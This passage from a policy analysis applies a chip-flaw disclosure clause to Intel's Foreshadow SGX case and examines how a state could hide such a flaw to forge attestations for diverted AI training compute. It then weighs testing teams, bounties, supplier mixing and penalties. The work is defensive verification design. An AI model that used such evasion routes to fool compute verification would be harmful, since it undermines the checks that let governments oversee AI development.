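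The ban on inferring cheating still allows states to re-examine old evidence, which a newly found flaw is a good reason to do. It stops them from treating proof that the inspected party could have forged evidence as proof that it did. Daley describes similar reasoning in the debate over banning nuclear tests. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity can muffle its seismic signal, and opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions under which this would work best. They then argued that any remaining chance of evasion ruled the treaty out. A flaw in a chip would give opponents of an AI agreement the same kind of argument, backed by a working demonstration. A government determined to leave would still leave, but it would have to break the clause or find another reason.

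The weakest paragraph is probably the third, because China would still have to trust an American designer that says nothing for the first eight days. A shorter testing period would give less cause for suspicion but produce more unconfirmed notices.

### The clause applied to Foreshadow

Suppose that in 2018 the United States and China had relied on Intel's SGX enclaves to check each other's data centres, and that the clause had been in force. In this table, the dates of the two reports and the eventual publication are real. The other dates assume that everyone obeyed the clause and used all the time it allowed.

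| Date in 2018 | Event | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | The Leuven researchers report Foreshadow to Intel | The researchers and Intel |
| 4 January | Intel forwards the report | The joint body as well |
| 11 January | The joint body notifies both states; attestations from affected processors become provisional | Both governments, without the method |
| 13 January | Extra inspections begin | Operators can see that something is wrong |
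| 23 January | The second team reports the flaw to Intel | The second team, which found it independently |
| 25 January | The joint body issues a public warning | Everyone knows that the flaw exists |
| 10 July | The method is due for publication, unless both states agree to wait | Possibly everyone |
| 14 August | The actual publication date | Everyone |

Both governments would have learned of the flaw at the same moment on day 8, 215 days before the public did. The clause would have applied whether or not the Leuven researchers had already shown Intel a forged attestation, because reading enclave memory is enough to trigger it.

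The run also shows that attestations from the affected processors would have stayed provisional for at least 215 days, from 11 January to 14 August, and longer if Intel needed time to replace keys. At the earlier illustrative price of $4.8 million a day for 100,000 idle chips, a pause of that length would have cost about $1 billion. The clause therefore relies on inspections and leaves pauses to a separate decision. But inspectors would have had to keep up the extra visits for seven months, which is a long time for what the agreement treated as an emergency measure.

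The other problem is the July deadline. Intel and its partners took until 14 August to coordinate their release, so both states would have had to agree to wait another 35 days. A state with few secrets in SGX enclaves could have refused, or asked for something in return. Letting the joint body grant one short extension on its own authority would reduce that leverage.

If either of the two related flaws Intel found had exposed data held under the agreement, it would have started a new countdown and another round of notices. The parties would need to combine notices about related flaws, because otherwise the repeated rounds would keep inspectors on site indefinitely.

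### A state that finds a flaw and says nothing

The example so far assumes that everyone obeys the clause. If one state's intelligence service had discovered Foreshadow by itself on 1 August 2017, the clause would have given it until 4 August to tell the joint body. The service could instead have said nothing, and its government could have started forging attestations.

The clause more than halves the time the silent state can cheat, even though that state ignores its duty to report. The Leuven researchers report the flaw 155 days later, and eight days after that the forged attestations stop counting, so the state has cheated for 163 days. Without the clause, it could have cheated for 378 days, until the publication in August 2018. But in the earlier example of 100,000 diverted chips, 163 days is still long enough for a training run larger than Grok 4's, if no other check catches it.

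That result depends on an outsider finding the same flaw. If nobody does, the clause changes nothing.

It would be very difficult to prove afterwards that the state had known about the flaw, because the best evidence would be in its own classified files. If outsiders found the flaw later, the state could claim that it had learned of it from them or had discovered it only a day before. Forged attestations look genuine and may leave no trace in any log. An accuser with a spy or an intercepted message might rather lose the argument than reveal the source. States could also honestly disagree about what counts as knowing, since an engineer may notice odd behaviour in a chip months before anyone realises that it allows forgery.

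Two American cases suggest how hard it is to prove that a state knew about a flaw and kept it secret. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The agency denied it, and nobody has published proof either way. In the second case, former officials told Nakashima and Timberg for a 2017 *Washington Post* article that the NSA had used a flaw in Windows for more than five years. This became public because someone obtained the agency's tools and published them, and an agreement cannot count on such a theft. Even with the Krasnoyarsk radar, a building that satellites could photograph, it took six years to get an admission.

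### Making silence less useful

Since concealment is so hard to prove, the more promising remedies try to shorten the time for which a concealed flaw is useful.

**Joint testing teams** would shorten the time a flaw stays secret by looking for the flaws that states might be withholding. At the rediscovery rates published for popular software, roughly 15% a year, a flaw would stay secret for about six years on average. If a well-funded team raised the rate to 50% a year, the average would fall to about 17 months. Both figures assume a constant rate, and nobody knows what rate a testing team could achieve. Even 17 months would be far too long for states to rely on attestation alone.

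Scientists from rival states have worked together on verification before. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An international group of experts also spent two decades developing methods that governments later built into the treaty banning nuclear tests. Daley thinks an AI version of that group would have to move much faster, in short cycles that states could start separately or unofficially. Because the teams' members go home, each state could send competent people, learn how the other side searches for flaws, and keep its best discoveries out of the shared work. The parties could reduce this risk by having the team send every finding to the joint body the day it is made, but they could not stop a member from withholding an idea.

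**Bounties** would pay outsiders to search for flaws. The sums needed are small compared with the value of the computing at stake. A $5 million reward would cost about as much as leaving 100,000 chips idle for a day. In 2018, Intel offered up to $250,000 for flaws related to Meltdown and Spectre. The agreement's bounty would also have to cover physical attacks, which Intel and AMD often treat as out of scope, and researchers would need access to any special verification devices, whether bought or borrowed. An intelligence service could outbid the joint body for a flaw it wanted badly, but it could not easily pay everyone who might find the same flaw to keep quiet, and many academics would rather publish than sell.

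**Mixing chip suppliers** can make cheating harder or easier, depending on how the agreement uses them. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of secretly holding a usable forgery flaw in each of two makes of chip, and the two chances are independent. If every computation needs an attestation from both makes, the state can cheat only if it has a flaw in both, which has a 4% chance. If half its data halls use one make and half use the other, a flaw in either make lets it cheat in the halls that use that make. The chance that it has at least one such flaw is 36%, compared with 20% if every hall used the same make.

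Assuming that different suppliers' flaws are independent is optimistic, since TEE.fail exposed secrets on both Intel and AMD machines. A second supplier also gives anyone trying to steal data another set of chips to attack. The best use of mixed suppliers is therefore probably to have one company's chips do the computing and another's sign the records of it.

**Penalties** alone would have to be enormous to deter concealment. If the chance of proving concealment is 5%, a state that weighs the odds will stay silent unless the penalty is more than 20 times as large as the gain. Daley suggests graduated consequences for violations in general, such as more inspections or the suspension of market access. Neither seems likely to be 20 times as large as the gain from a decisive lead in AI. A heavy penalty could also discourage a new government from reporting a flaw that its predecessor had hidden.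 The agreement could offer leniency to a state that reports late but voluntarily, provided that it also identifies any attestations it forged.

Penalties would work better if they applied to conduct that the other side can see. A designer's email records can show when it received a report and when it forwarded the report. Inspectors know whether the inspected party let them in within 48 hours, and whether its logs match the fingerprints it sent earlier. A state that conceals a flaw and uses it must still pass these checks when somebody else reports the flaw, and refusing them would be a breach that the other side could prove without spying.
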